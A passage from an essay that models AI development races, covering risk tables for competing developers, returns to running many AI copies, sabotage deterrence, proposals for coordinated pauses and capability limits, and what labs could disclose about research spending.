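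s = µ/(e · n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

The table gives the risk for µ = 2 under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
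| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the risk depends on the leader's margin. The leader chooses a safety level s equal to its lead divided by e, which is just enough that the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety further. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead takes no risk.

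Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, at µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

The teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores for every major model, so the last column is probably more realistic.

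Beliefs about copies affect the race mainly through e, which measures how much developers mind a rival's success. If five uninformed developers believe that the first to run millions of copies will dominate everyone else, they act as if e were 1, and the risk is 60%. If they think there is an even chance of that, and otherwise wouldn't mind a rival's success, e is 0.5 and the risk is 20%. At 0.4 there is no risk. The calculation doesn't include the true returns to copies, so the risk is the same whether or not the developers' belief is correct.

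Faster research could also make developers more tempted to skimp on testing. For a developer that builds a new system every year, two weeks of testing lengthens the cycle by about 4%. If copies shortened the cycle to a month, the same two weeks would lengthen it by nearly half.

The percentages mean little because the race in the model has a single finish line, all teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, and safety work never helps anyone win. Real developers can lose customers by releasing an unreliable system, so safety work can help them compete. Armstrong and colleagues also assume from the start that the first AI will be extremely powerful, which is much of what the argument about copies is supposed to establish.

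### What racing gains under different returns

If returns to additional copies fall steeply and progress does not compound, a developer gains little by racing. At λ = 0.4, ten times as many copies make progress only 2.5 times as fast, and a rival that automates later soon makes up most of the difference. The developer could spend a few extra months on safety without losing much for long.

Compounding changes this even if each extra copy adds just as little. In the earlier example, two developers have equal chips, one is four months behind the other, λ is 0.6, and copies at first make progress eight times as fast. The table compares that example's r of 0.7 with an r of 1.2.

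| Returns to research effort | Leader's advantage in software efficiency when the follower automates | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 24-fold | 9-fold |
| r = 1.2 | 890-fold | 41,000-fold |

Scarce experiments and minimum training times would greatly reduce the figures in the second row, but the contrast with the first would remain. In the first row, the advantage is already fading after two months, though a leader might still do something irreversible while it lasts. In the second, each month of delay sets a developer back more than the month before. Estimates of r fall on both sides of one, so developers can't rule out either case, and a developer that fears losing will probably plan for the second.

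If experiments are the bottleneck, developers will race for chips instead. At σ = 0.5, going from 200,000 copies to 20 million adds almost nothing, while doubling the chips for experiments doubles the maximum that any number of copies could achieve. Anthropic also expects computing power to set the pace once AI systems can build their successors without people, unless those systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

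A race for chips would be slower than a race in software, and easier to watch because outsiders can count chip sales and photograph data centres from space. It would also meet more political resistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Durable leads and threats of sabotage

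In his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued for export controls by suggesting that a country with a temporary lead in AI might be able to make it durable, because AI systems can help build better ones. He was unsure how long such a lead would last.

The racing model offers some support for his policy, since a leader with a larger lead can be more careful. But the belief behind the policy, that the first lead will be permanent, encourages risk by raising e. A leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses complete safety if e is 0.5, but accepts a 50% risk of disaster if e is 1. Convincing everyone of that belief could therefore cancel the benefit of a larger lead.

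A state that expects to fall permanently behind might also try to stop its rival by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a system of deterrence built around this threat. Their argument starts by imagining a developer that runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made AI progress only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

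"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that no major power would let a rival use copies of a top AI researcher to gain a strategic advantage unopposed. States would threaten to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

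Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, and a missile launch is easy to detect. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a state would need to know how far a secret software project had got. It would also need to be confident that sabotage would stop the project and that the rival would not treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war.

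Diminishing returns also make sabotage less effective. A developer that lost nine tenths of its chips in an attack would still do research at 20% to 40% of its earlier pace, for λ between 0.7 and 0.4, as long as a copy of the model's files survived. If progress compounded, rivals would have little time to notice the project and respond. Threats of sabotage would work best if experiments were the bottleneck and had to run at a few enormous sites, which are easy to find and hard to replace.

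The worst mistake would be to start a war over a lead that would have faded anyway. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to act pre-emptively. They suggest that countries share incident reports, run war games, and make clear in advance whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research.

### Proposals to slow down together

In its June 2026 statement, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thinks a pause by one lab alone would mostly change who is in front.

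Verification is the hard part, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continues while the others stop could take the lead. The temptation to cheat depends on the returns to copies. Suppose two developers were level and one secretly ran its copies for four months while the other paused. The cheating developer's software would then be 24 times as efficient as its rival's at r = 0.7 and 890 times at r = 1.2 (first column of results in the table). An inspection that takes months to uncover cheating might be good enough at r = 0.7 but useless at r = 1.2.

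OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its goal in October 2025 was to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of the research by then, alongside people. They also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

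Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that in November Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric for deciding when to slow down. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score means better prediction. Each lab would promise not to go below an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

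In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not set the first limit or the test for passing it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage, because rivals would have to stop at the same points.

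Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a rule that would make developers stop until they had shown adequate safeguards. But the limit can change, so its strictness depends on who decides when to move it, and the essay was written by people who run one of the companies the rule would restrain.

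Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

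Those are the skills a copy needs for research, so a developer could keep making its copies better researchers without exceeding the limit. The limit also wouldn't restrict the number of copies, so a developer at the threshold could still run 20 million of them and have them work on making each one cheaper to run. If progress depends heavily on the number of copies, an agreement would also have to restrict how much computing power goes to automated research.

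Other proposals would limit the pace of progress directly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period, and develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

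Any agreement among today's leaders would also be temporary unless others joined. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to keep approaching today's frontier, and the best open-weight models are only months behind it.

### What developers could disclose

AI companies hold most of the evidence that would settle how much copies add. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how far AI has automated research, how fast algorithms are improving, and how much computing power, data and slow processes hold progress back. They also ask for a breakdown of each company's research spending on staff, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share spent running AI systems.

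The shares are useful because, in a company that divides its budget efficiently, they show how much weight each input has in research effort. The growth of total effort is then an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share. Suppose a developer reported these figures for one year:

| Input | Share of research spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30% | 2-fold |
| Experiments | 60% | 3-fold |
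| Running copies | 10% | 20-fold |

Research effort would have grown by a factor of 2^0.3 × 3^0.6 × 20^0.1, or about 3.2. If software efficiency tripled in the same year, it doubled about 0.94 times for each doubling of effort. A rival who knew only that the staff had doubled would calculate 1.58 doublings instead of 0.94, and could conclude that progress was about to compound.

The figures would also show how little the extra copies were adding. If copies had a 10% share of spending, doubling them would raise research effort by only about 7%. That could change as copies took over more of the staff's work, and the calculation fits steady growth better than a sudden jump. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if a company spends badly, its spending shares still reflect what it believes about its inputs, so governments could tell whether a developer was betting on copies or mostly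 buying chips for experiments.

Some disclosure has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. But Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's assessment, saying the details could speed up other developers.

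Secrecy of this kind is a problem because rivals and governments have to guess, and may guess too high. But in the racing model, some openness is dangerous too, because teams usually take more risks when they know how close the others are. The two concerns apply to different information. Data on returns could lower e by showing that a follower would catch up, whereas a close second that sees data on who is ahead mostly learns that it could still win.

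Companies could therefore publish the shares of their spending without the totals, and give the rest in confidence to a government or an auditor, who could publish estimates of the returns for the whole industry. If those estimates were high, developers would have more reason to race, so governments would be wise to have a way of verifying a slowdown ready before the estimates come out.
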